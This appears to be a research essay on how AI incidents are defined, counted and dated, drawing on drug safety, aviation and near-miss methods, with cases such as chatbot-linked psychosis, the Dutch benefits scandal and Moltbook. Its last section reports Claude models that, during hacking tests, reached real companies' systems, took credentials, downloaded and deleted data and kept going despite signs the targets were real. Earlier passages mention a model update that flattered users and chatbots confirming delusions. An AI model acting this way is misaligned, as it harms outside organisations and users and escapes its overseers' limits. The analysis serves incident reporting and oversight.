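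People having their first episode of psychosis may be one group at higher risk. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that they made up 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre, apparently the one in Tennessee described earlier. This figure would suggest a higher risk only if first episodes were less common among other patients with psychosis who use chatbots.

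An evenly spread harm might still show up in the total number of reports. VAERS staff look for side effects that people report more often than expected. The expected number would be hard to estimate for an AI system, though, because the number of reports also depends on publicity and on how much people use the system.

Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a broader approach called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they show a pattern, for example by restoring an earlier version of a model. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Because all the reports concern one system, the administrator can compare the people who report with the people who use it, which is not possible with a database of news events involving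 many systems.

Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. Social media posts sometimes serve the same purpose, as when complaints alerted OpenAI that a GPT-4o update had made the model flatter users. But posts about a failure are unlikely to spread if it affects few people or is dull to read about.

Aggregated individual reporting suits repeated harm, where each victim may know that something went wrong. It is less suited to chatbots that mislead people gradually. Anthropic found that users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs positively more often than conversations in general. Even users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Such users are unlikely to file a report.

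### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

A developer can search its users' conversations for signs of trouble without waiting for complaints. This makes its data particularly useful for standing conditions, such as ongoing psychological harm, which have no clear start or end. OpenAI published figures of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Anthropic's figures appear in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

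| Company | What it looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| **OpenAI** | Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| **OpenAI** | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| **Anthropic** | Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
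| **Anthropic** | Signs that a user's view of reality had been distorted | 0.048% of conversations |
| **Anthropic** | Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI's figures correspond to at least 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning. Some people are in both groups, so the two numbers cannot be added. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking combined, and so leave out most of the people in OpenAI's separate suicide category.

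OpenAI's figures include people in a manic episode even if ChatGPT responds well and they then seek treatment, so the figures do not measure harm. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the true cases, and that its estimates may change as its methods do. The figures date from October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published newer ones.

Sharma and colleagues looked at the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's condition. They define people as disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A language model rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs about reality, "severe" means that the chatbot invented information or confirmed a delusion, for example by telling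 a user that they were right about a government plot.

This is still only potential harm, because a user might ignore the reply. The researchers therefore looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Anthropic describes these signs as reasonable evidence but not confirmation. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But some people might have sent a similar message without Claude's help.

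Signs of harm appeared in roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The researchers looked for them in both groups, which together made up about 0.49% of all conversations, and found them in 0.048%. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% of conversations with severe potential would wrongly suggest that most of those led to harm, because it leaves out the moderate ones.

The severe category may also be less precise than it looks. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate conversation rated severe as agreement. Moderate conversations are about five times as common as severe ones. If the model wrongly rated just 5% of them as severe, those errors would account for about 0.02 percentage points of the reported 0.076% severe rate, or roughly a quarter.

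The two companies' rates cover different categories and use different units. A person who has 20 conversations in a week counts once for OpenAI and 20 times for Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the result comes from conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic says the cause could be a change in its users or in what they rate. As models improve, for instance, users may complain less about ordinary mistakes, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of those rated.

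### Alarms that respond to change

A rule designed for discrete events does not work for continuous harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that harm spread continuously around the world would always meet their criteria for an international response. Assessors would have to either escalate it permanently, which would make escalation meaningless, or ignore it.

One proposal is tolerance-based monitoring, which triggers a response when a harm becomes abnormally frequent, severe or concentrated. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way, by comparing their losses with a baseline and escalating when the losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for chatbots, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure each one continuously and report sudden spikes, sustained increases or rates above a fixed threshold.

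This approach would prevent permanent alarms, but an alarm based only on change would miss a high, steady rate of harm. In the earlier example, if monitoring began after the system's release, the baseline would be 2.02%, and the system could cause 2,000 extra relapses every year without setting off the alarm.

A slow increase can escape notice too. Suppose a company compares each quarter with the one before and reports any rise of more than 10%. If the rate of harm grows by 1% a month, each quarter is only about 3% worse than the last, so the company never reports the increase, even though the rate is 43% higher after three years.

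A fixed baseline would catch the slow increase but not a harm that was already present when monitoring began. A chatbot has no earlier period to use as a baseline, because there were no conversations before its release. Researchers could compare its users' health with that of non-users, but again the two groups may differ.

A fixed limit on the share of conversations with signs of delusion in which the chatbot confirms the delusion would be more practical. Some users will show such signs however good the chatbot is, but it does not have to confirm their delusions. A regulator could set the limit to apply from the first day, and it would not rise if the chatbot got worse.

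Someone other than the developer should set the limit and be able to check the data. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have most of the relevant information and the least incentive to report it. If developers also set their own limits, a company with a harmful product could choose one so high that the product would never exceed it.

### Should incident databases record these harms?

One view is that incident databases should leave diffuse harm to surveys and developers' data. A database of news reports does not show how many people used a system or what would have happened without it, so it cannot give a rate of harm. Adding a population-wide harm also makes the incident total harder to interpret, because the AI Incident Database counts its record of OpenAI's disclosure as one incident, the same as a single car crash.

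A survey that asks people whether a chatbot has harmed them will miss those who have not noticed the harm. A better survey would ask users and non-users the same questions about their health, without mentioning AI as a possible cause. Developers' data is also limited, because developers decide what to measure and whether to publish it, and they rarely learn what happened to users afterwards. Anthropic itself calls for interviews, studies that follow users over several conversations, and randomised trials.

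Paeth and colleagues argue for recording these harms anyway. They consider harms to society among the most important to identify, even though they are the hardest to analyse, and wrote in 2024 that the AI Incident Database included them. One example is a record about YouTube, which allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The database's 2026 guide, described earlier, is stricter about such claims.

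Incident databases should include diffuse harm, even though surveys and developers' data clearly measure it better. A journalist or regulator who searches for a product should be able to find a study showing that it harmed people, even if the developer has stopped publishing figures. Databases could give such findings their own type of record and leave them out of the incident total. Editors would no longer have to file measured harm as an "issue".

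Each record would need to include the outcome, the population, the period, the comparison group and the estimated number of extra cases, with its range. A record for rofecoxib would list an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease caused by the drug in the United States between 1999 and 2004. It would also include the estimation method, which combined relative risks from trials with a range of background rates, but no patients' names.

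## Delayed harms, time limits and proof of cause

The record for rofecoxib can cover the years when people were taking the drug, because the extra heart attacks occurred mainly among current users. Other harms appear long after contact with a system has ended. A case definition that includes them needs a time limit, the longest delay allowed between exposure and harm. The EVALI definition allowed up to 90 days between vaping and the first symptoms. The US order on crashes involving automated driving allows up to 30 seconds between the system's last use and the crash.

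### What a time limit counts and misses

A short limit excludes most coincidences but misses late harm, and a long limit does the reverse. Suppose a faulty credit score wrongly marks down 100,000 people, and 200 of them eventually lose their homes because of it. The delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of two years, so the harm is most likely soon after the faulty score and becomes steadily rarer. The share of the 200 losses that happen within *w* years is:

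1 − e^(−*w*/2)

Another 100 people in the group lose their homes each year for unrelated reasons.

| Time limit | Losses caused by the score | Coincidences | Share of counted cases that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 44 | 50 | 47% |
| **1 year** | 79 | 100 | 44% |
| **2 years** | 126 | 200 | 39% |
| **5 years** | 184 | 500 | 27% |
| **10 years** | 199 | 1,000 | 17% |

Each extra year adds 100 coincidences but fewer and fewer true cases. The fifth year adds only 11.

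An analyst who knows the background rate can subtract the expected coincidences, but their number still varies by chance. With a two-year limit, the excess of 126 cases is about nine times the standard deviation of that number. With a limit of six months or ten years, the excess is only about six times the standard deviation. A limit of two or three years would therefore best detect the harm, though it would miss many of the victims.

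A different pattern of delays would need a different limit. If the delays followed a normal distribution with an average of five years and a standard deviation of one year, a one-year limit would count 100 coincidences and almost certainly no true cases. A definition that accepted only delays of three to seven years would count 191 of the 200 true cases and 400 coincidences. So a definition may need a minimum delay as well as a maximum.

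Nobody knows the pattern of delays for a new system. Two years after its release, every known case has a delay of less than two years, which makes a short time limit look adequate. Analysts can correct for late reports to some extent, but only if they have some idea of how long the delays are.

### A cancer that appeared a generation later

Doctors once prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst was treating young women with vaginal cancer at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had no record of the disease in a woman under 50 before 1966. Several of the patients' mothers mentioned taking DES.

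In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the link with a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. For each of eight patients, they found four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of the patient. They interviewed all 40 women's mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the 32 other mothers.

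This result is very hard to explain by chance. In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the probability that she would be the patient's mother all seven times would be (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125.

Eight patients were enough because the cancer is extremely rare in young women who were not exposed to DES. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that followed 4,822 exposed women and found four cases, when 0.15 would be expected. About 96% of those cases were therefore above the expected number, compared with only 1 in 101 relapses in the earlier example of ten million users.

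Starting with the patients also spared the researchers from following a huge number of exposed women. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report, states that about 1 in 750 exposed daughters develops the cancer. Herbst and colleagues found one case linked to 675 patients whom another Boston hospital had treated with DES. They saw this as a reason for caution, but it fits the later estimate well. The 675 pregnancies would have produced about 340 daughters, so one would expect one case or none.

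A more serious weakness of the study was that bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, though these links were weaker. Doctors prescribed DES for those problems, so the problems themselves might have explained some of the association. Later research confirmed that DES was responsible.

The delays were long and varied. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that doctors diagnosed most cases between the ages of 14 and 22, with a small second peak at 42. A ten-year limit from the mother's treatment would have excluded nearly all of them, and a 25-year limit would have missed the second peak.

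White and colleagues looked for late cases in cancer registries that covered 91.4% of the US population. Among women born between 1947 and 1971, they found 186 cases at ages 45 to 49, when about 58 would be expected. The estimated rate was 3.2 times the expected rate, but the data were compatible with a ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 15.8.

The registries did not show whose mothers had taken DES, so White and colleagues had to treat every woman born in those years as possibly exposed. Including unexposed women dilutes the measured effect. If 3% of a generation had 20 times the usual risk, the rate for the whole generation would rise by only 57%.

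Few AI harms are as distinctive as this cancer. Debt, depression and job loss are common without AI, so eight cases of any of them would seldom establish a link to AI.

### Dating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard to date as an AI incident because it involved common harms and several causes. Tax officials often reclaimed a family's entire childcare allowance over a small error, and wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts.

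The algorithm was a risk model that scored applications, and officials then examined those with the highest scores. The dates below come from Dutch official bodies, except for the risk model's start date, which comes from Amnesty International's 2021 investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **2013** | The tax authority starts using the risk model |
| **2014** | Officials stop payments to families who used one childminding agency |
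| **March 2016 to October 2018** | The model uses whether an applicant is Dutch as a risk indicator, according to the data protection authority |
| **August 2017** | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 of the agency's families |
| **December 2020** | The parliamentary committee publishes its report |

The harm has no clear end date either. The model stopped using nationality in 2018, but families still had debts, and the government was still compensating parents years later. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes an end date but doesn't define it as either the repair of the system or the end of the harm. Their own template uses the date when the system returned to "normal functioning". By that definition, the Dutch scandal would be recorded as over while families were still suffering from it.

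Paeth and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database's record with the year 2018, which matches neither the start of the model nor the first public warning. If a database can hold only one date, 2013 is the most defensible for a record about the risk model, because the model could not have caused harm before then. A record about discrimination by nationality should start in March 2016. Either record should mark the date of first harm as estimated, as Sidhu and colleagues' template allows, and give the date of recognition separately. Researchers could then use the date of first harm to chart when systems did harm, and both dates to chart how quickly people noticed.

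It is also unclear how much of the harm the algorithm caused, and the parliamentary committee gave no estimate. The 232 families in the ombudsman's report came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, so removing the risk model would probably not have spared them. For a family whom officials examined only because of a high score, the model was a necessary cause, even though the repayment rules determined how much the family had to pay. Separating the two groups would require a record of why officials selected each file.

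Paeth and colleagues attribute children's placement in foster care to the accusations. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection orders more likely overall. Some placements may still have resulted from the scandal, but a database should not count every later placement as part of the harm.

### Loss of skill

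An AI tool can also cause harm when nobody is using it, if people who have come to rely on it perform worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies.

The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

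Nobody can tell which 39 patients account for the difference. An adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, so any harm to those patients would appear long after the doctors' performance fell.

The study was observational, and something other than lost skill may explain the result. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Since this kind of AI usually raises detection, that figure suggests that patients or working conditions had changed too. The decline without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything.

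All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill. It also covers too short a period to show whether performance continued to fall. The study is good evidence that detection fell but weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and then measure all the doctors' performance without it at regular intervals.

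A case definition for this harm could count centres where unaided detection has fallen by more than a set amount since they introduced AI. Centres would need to measure unaided detection before introducing AI, because they cannot measure that baseline afterwards.

### Grading the cause of a single case

Drug-safety assessors rarely have proof that a drug harmed a particular patient, so they grade the likelihood. One widely used scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), has six categories. The right-hand column of the table below shows how they might apply to a person whose delusions worsened during chatbot use.

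| Category | Requirements for a drug | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping, and a specific, recognised reaction; recurrence on restarting if necessary | Rarely achievable, since no delusion is specific to chatbots |
| **Probable** | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and improvement after stopping | Delusions worsen during use and ease after it stops, and no other cause seems likely |
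| **Possible** | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the event | The person also had an earlier psychosis or had stopped taking medication |
| **Unlikely** | Improbable timing, and other causes are plausible | Delusions had become severe before the first conversation |
| **Conditional** | Assessors need more data, or are examining it | The company is still searching for the logs |
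| **Unassessable** | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it | The logs no longer exist, and witnesses disagree |

The last two categories would be especially useful for AI incidents because they distinguish cases where more evidence is expected from cases where there will never be enough. The "known" and "potential" labels that annotators now use do not make this distinction.

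Improvement after stopping is weaker evidence of cause for a chatbot than for many drugs. Someone who stops using a chatbot during a crisis may enter hospital and start medication the same week, and any of these changes could explain the recovery. Asking someone to start again to see whether their delusions return would be unethical, although some people go back to the chatbot on their own.

The scale also works poorly for delayed harm. Exposure to DES ended before the daughters were born, so there was nothing for them to stop. An assessor who applied the criteria strictly could not grade their cancers above "possible", even though the drug caused nearly all the cancers in exposed young women.

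For delayed harm, a definition should therefore let population evidence raise the grade. If an outcome is *R* times as common among exposed people as among otherwise similar unexposed people, the extra cases make up this share of all cases in the exposed group:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

The share exceeds one half when *R* is more than 2. In the DES study of 4,822 women, the share was well above one half. A definition could label a case "probable" when the share exceeds one half, as long as the individual's timing fits and the two groups are comparable.

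### Indirect causes in the European draft

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 has a simpler test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. It is enough for this to be probable.

A later human decision does not break the causal link, because the cause may be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

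This wording also covers contributory causes, as long as each was necessary. In the Dutch case, a high risk score would count for a family whom officials would otherwise have left alone, even though the repayment rules were also necessary for the harm. The test works less well if either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a faulty AI score and an equally faulty manual check would each have led a lender to refuse an applicant. Neither was necessary, so under the test neither might count as a cause of the harm. The OECD's reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, avoids this problem by letting a reporter call the AI either a direct cause or a contributing factor.

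The draft also excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors or from use that was neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable. Providers may disagree with regulators about what was foreseeable, particularly when people use a general chatbot for health advice.

Loss of skill would probably fall outside the European definition. The AI in the Polish study may have worked as intended, and it was switched off during the examinations where detection fell.

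The draft sets no maximum delay between a malfunction and the harm. If a credit score causes serious harm that is discovered seven years later, the provider's 15-day period starts when it becomes aware of the incident. This approach covers late harm, but the provider may no longer have the evidence to assess it.

### Replaying a decision

An investigator with the right records can sometimes test what would have happened without the fault. A credit-scoring model, for example, usually gives the same result for the same data, so the investigator can change an applicant's postcode, run the model again and see whether a refusal becomes an approval.

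A conversation allows only part of this test. An investigator who has the original model could send it the same messages 100 times. If 60 replies endorsed the user's delusion, the harmful reply was typical of that version, and if only one did, it was a rare failure. But the user's later messages depended on the original replies, and nobody can find out what that person would have done after a better reply. A trial that randomly assigns users to different versions can estimate the average effect on the group, but not the effect on this person.

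Even the partial test is impossible if the company has deleted the model. By the time someone recognises a delayed harm, the company may have replaced the model several times, and testing the current version could be misleading. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Besides the weights, an investigator needs the hidden instructions, safety filters, stored memories and settings that shaped the replies at the time.

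### Which records to keep, and for how long

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of each component of an AI agent, a system that can act on a user's behalf. For the model, the log would include prompts, material from websites, reasoning traces, planned actions and final outputs. An investigator could then see whether the model made a mistake and whether a filter failed to catch it.

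Sidhu and colleagues add version identifiers, configuration settings and a dated history of changes, including changes to safeguards. They also recommend storing logs in a way that makes tampering detectable. For indirect harm, organisations should also record what a human decided after seeing the AI's output, and why. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a doctor relied on a faulty risk score or would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

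Companies may delete such records too early. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that finding delayed and diffuse effects may require keeping logs for long periods, but a Google service it mentions kept logs for only 72 hours under its "no logging" terms. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. In the credit-score example, only 44 of the 200 people would lose their homes before a six-month log expired. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system and does not show what the system did to a particular person.

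Even the six-month rule does not apply yet. It is in Chapter III of the AI Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of that chapter.

The draft guidance on Article 73 protects evidence after an incident. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and the draft lists changes to log files as an example. But this duty begins only once there is an incident to investigate, so it does not stop a provider from deleting logs years earlier under its ordinary policy.

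The retention period should cover at least the definition's time limit plus the time people need to recognise and report the harm. If the credit-score definition had a five-year limit and reports usually took up to a year, the lender would need to keep its records for six years after each decision. For harms whose delay is unknown, a regulator could start with a long period and shorten it as evidence accumulates, because a short initial period would let organisations delete records that might justify a longer one.

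Keeping all logs for decades would put users' privacy at risk. Conversations with chatbots can reveal illnesses, crimes and family conflicts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymised data. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting logs before including them in incident reports, and storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

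A company could delete the full text of most conversations after some months, but preserve it when a user complains or asks the company to keep it. It could keep a short exposure record for much longer, with a coded user identity, the dates and amount of use, and the model version. Under strict safeguards, researchers could link these records to health data to compare people who used different versions.

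The short record could not show what a chatbot told any one person, but with it, later researchers would not have to treat a whole generation as exposed, as White and colleagues had to with DES. Even a good registry can lose cases if the rules change before the harm appears. White and colleagues note that reports to the main US registry of these cancers declined after a health-privacy law took effect in 2003, when many of the daughters were reaching middle age.

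## Near misses and hazards

The logs that investigators use to trace a delayed harm also record events that nearly caused harm. Aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry study these near misses because they are far more common than accidents and often expose the same weaknesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that studied only the major harms would have few cases to learn from, and could learn from them only after patients had been seriously hurt.

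Near misses are hard to count because almost anything could have caused harm. Any car that passes a cyclist could have hit her, just as any wrong answer from a chatbot could have misled someone. Unless a definition specifies how close an event must come to harm, the count has no upper limit and observers will disagree about which events to include.

### Two near-miss definitions with exact criteria

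The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a near midair collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, or when a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The first criterion is a measurement, while the second depends on the judgement of the person reporting.

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising altitude under radar control at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is usually three nautical miles. If two aircraft breach both minimums at once, the event is a loss of separation, even if neither crew was alarmed.

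A computer can apply this rule to radar data, so the count doesn't have to depend on anyone filing a report. Analysts can also grade events by how much of the required distance was left. The rule is imperfect because it counts two aircraft four miles apart even if they are flying away from each other. But the same error occurs everywhere, so the count can still show a trend.

The World Health Organization (WHO) needed a rule for something that radar cannot measure. Its maternal near miss is a woman who nearly died from a complication during pregnancy or childbirth, or within 42 days of the end of the pregnancy, but survived. She must have had at least one of 25 markers of organ failure:

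| Type | Markers |
|---|---|
| **Clinical signs** | Acute cyanosis (blue skin from lack of oxygen); gasping; more than 40 or fewer than 6 breaths a minute; shock; low urine output despite fluids or diuretics; failure of the blood to clot; unconsciousness for at least 12 hours; unconsciousness with no heartbeat; stroke; uncontrollable fits or total paralysis; jaundice with pre-eclampsia |
| **Laboratory results** | Oxygen saturation below 90% for at least an hour; ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen below 200 mmHg; creatinine of at least 300 μmol/l; bilirubin above 100 μmol/l; blood pH below 7.1; lactate above 5 mmol/l; platelets below 50,000 per microlitre; unconsciousness with glucose and ketoacids in the urine |
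| **Treatment** | Continuous drugs to support blood pressure; hysterectomy after infection or bleeding; at least five units of red blood cells; ventilation for at least an hour, unrelated to anaesthesia; dialysis for acute kidney failure; resuscitation after cardiac arrest |

These women were seriously harmed, and some lost the ability to have children. Their cases count as near misses only with respect to death. A near-miss definition has to name the outcome that was narrowly avoided, because one event can be both a harm and a near miss for something worse.

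Souza and colleagues (2013) used the criteria in a WHO survey of 314,623 women at health facilities in 29 countries and found 2,538 near misses and 486 deaths. At those rates, a hospital with 2,000 births a year would have about three deaths but 16 near misses, and staff could ask the survivors what had happened.

The criteria also give a measure of care, the mortality index:

mortality index = deaths / (deaths + near misses)

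In the survey, the index was 486 / 3,024, or 16%. If a hospital improves its emergency care, some women who would have died will survive and be counted as near misses, so the near-miss count rises and the index falls.

Some markers depend on what a hospital can provide. A clinic with little blood in stock cannot transfuse five units, so it may miss cases that a richer hospital would count. Nelissen and colleagues (2013), who tested the criteria at a rural hospital in Tanzania, recommended lowering the transfusion threshold for such places.

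### Is there a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents?

If near misses and accidents occurred in a constant ratio, analysts could estimate one from the other. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that 330 similar accidents would include one major injury, 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a different ratio, with one serious injury for every ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

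Yorio and Moore (2018) studied records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more of the less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. This suggests that minor events give some warning of serious ones, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio between the two.

The evidence against a fixed ratio is stronger. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his figures. Barnett and Wang (2000) compared American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so reducing them does not necessarily reduce the risk of an explosion.

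The ratio also depends on the definition of a near miss. WHO's strict criteria gave about five near misses per death, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses per harmful event in health care. Dividing a count of near misses by 300 is therefore not a sound way to estimate AI harms. Near misses are more useful for finding weaknesses and for tracking one narrowly defined type of event over time.

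### How AI definitions treat events that harmed nobody

The AI Incident Database classifies near misses by what prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor define near harm as a chain of events that could easily have caused harm but for an external factor. That factor must be independent of the AI system, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not qualify. For example, if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is near harm and can be an incident, but it usually isn't near harm if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

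A weakness that has not led to a qualifying event is classed as an issue. McGregor and colleagues modelled this distinction between issues and events on computer security, where known software flaws are listed separately from the break-ins that exploit them. Companies can then fix a flaw before it harms anyone.

The safeguard rule excludes the many harmful requests that chatbots refuse every day. But the database would show no change if a robot's emergency shutdown operated ten times as often this year as last. Aviation reporting, by contrast, counts a loss of separation even if a cockpit alarm prevents the collision.

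The OECD's category is much wider. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses, and risks to the extent that these could lead to incidents. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly cause a death, another serious harm or a disaster, and several smaller hazards can together amount to a serious hazard.

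The OECD definition sets no probability or time limit for "plausibly". A driverless car that stops inches from a child is a hazard, and so is a flaw that might cause harm in five years. The "serious" tier separates hazards by how severe the harm could be, not by how close it came to happening. This breadth suits a warning system, but a count of OECD hazards would have little meaning.

AI has no obvious equivalent of separation distance. One candidate is the number of independent safeguards left between the system and the harm when the event ended. Investigators would have to check that each safeguard would have worked, and would need a separate threshold for each type of harm.

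Most laws do not require reports of near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required them as of April 2026, although California's clause on deceptive models applies before any harm occurs. They argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

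### Moltbook's exposed database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that its main database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the tokens could have let attackers impersonate agents, and Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

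The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1364* treats the Moltbook data exposure as an incident that allegedly harmed the site's users. It may not qualify under a later version of the database's guide, which generally classes a vulnerability without harmful exploitation as an issue and excludes data exposed through ordinary access-control failures unless an AI component caused the exposure. The editors could reply that the researchers did read private data. Wiz describes the site as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of its software, but the record does not list a coding tool among the systems involved.

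The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to label its entries, classes *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) as a hazard because no actual harm had been reported. It classes *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026), which has the same date, as an incident because that entry also covers financial scams and other harms on the platform. Both labels can be right because the entries concern different sets of events, which anyone counting Moltbook entries would need to know.

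Gomez and colleagues classed the exposure as a near miss. On their five-level scale, they put the actual harm at level two or three and the potential harm at four or five. Recording both levels is more informative than choosing between "incident" and "hazard".

### Claude's access to real systems

The second case did cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

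According to Anthropic, one model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. According to the September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Software that another model had published ran on 15 outside systems and led to a breach of a security company. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

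Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It now calls the incidents serious, although it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

| Definition | Moltbook's exposed database | Claude's access to real systems |
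|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One incident | Four incidents |
| OECD's monitor | A hazard in one entry, part of an incident in another | An incident |
| EU, Article 73 | Not reportable, because Moltbook is not a high-risk system | Probably not reportable, though the separate duty for general-purpose models may apply |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable | Apparently not reportable as loss of control, because Anthropic reported no death or injury |

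The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the first three breaches in one entry and describes the harm as "realized, not just potential". The AI Incident Database gives each of the three its own number. Its *Incident 1627* (2026) is dated July 30, the day of the disclosure, because Anthropic had said only that the earliest incident dated back to April. The fourth record is dated September, although Anthropic says that breach happened in January.

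These breaches were also near misses for something worse. An outside software repository's security system removed the harmful software after about an hour. If the software had stayed up for a week, it might have run on many more systems. The AI Incident Database requires this kind of independent intervention for near harm. A record that lists only the actual harm would omit how close the event came to being much larger.

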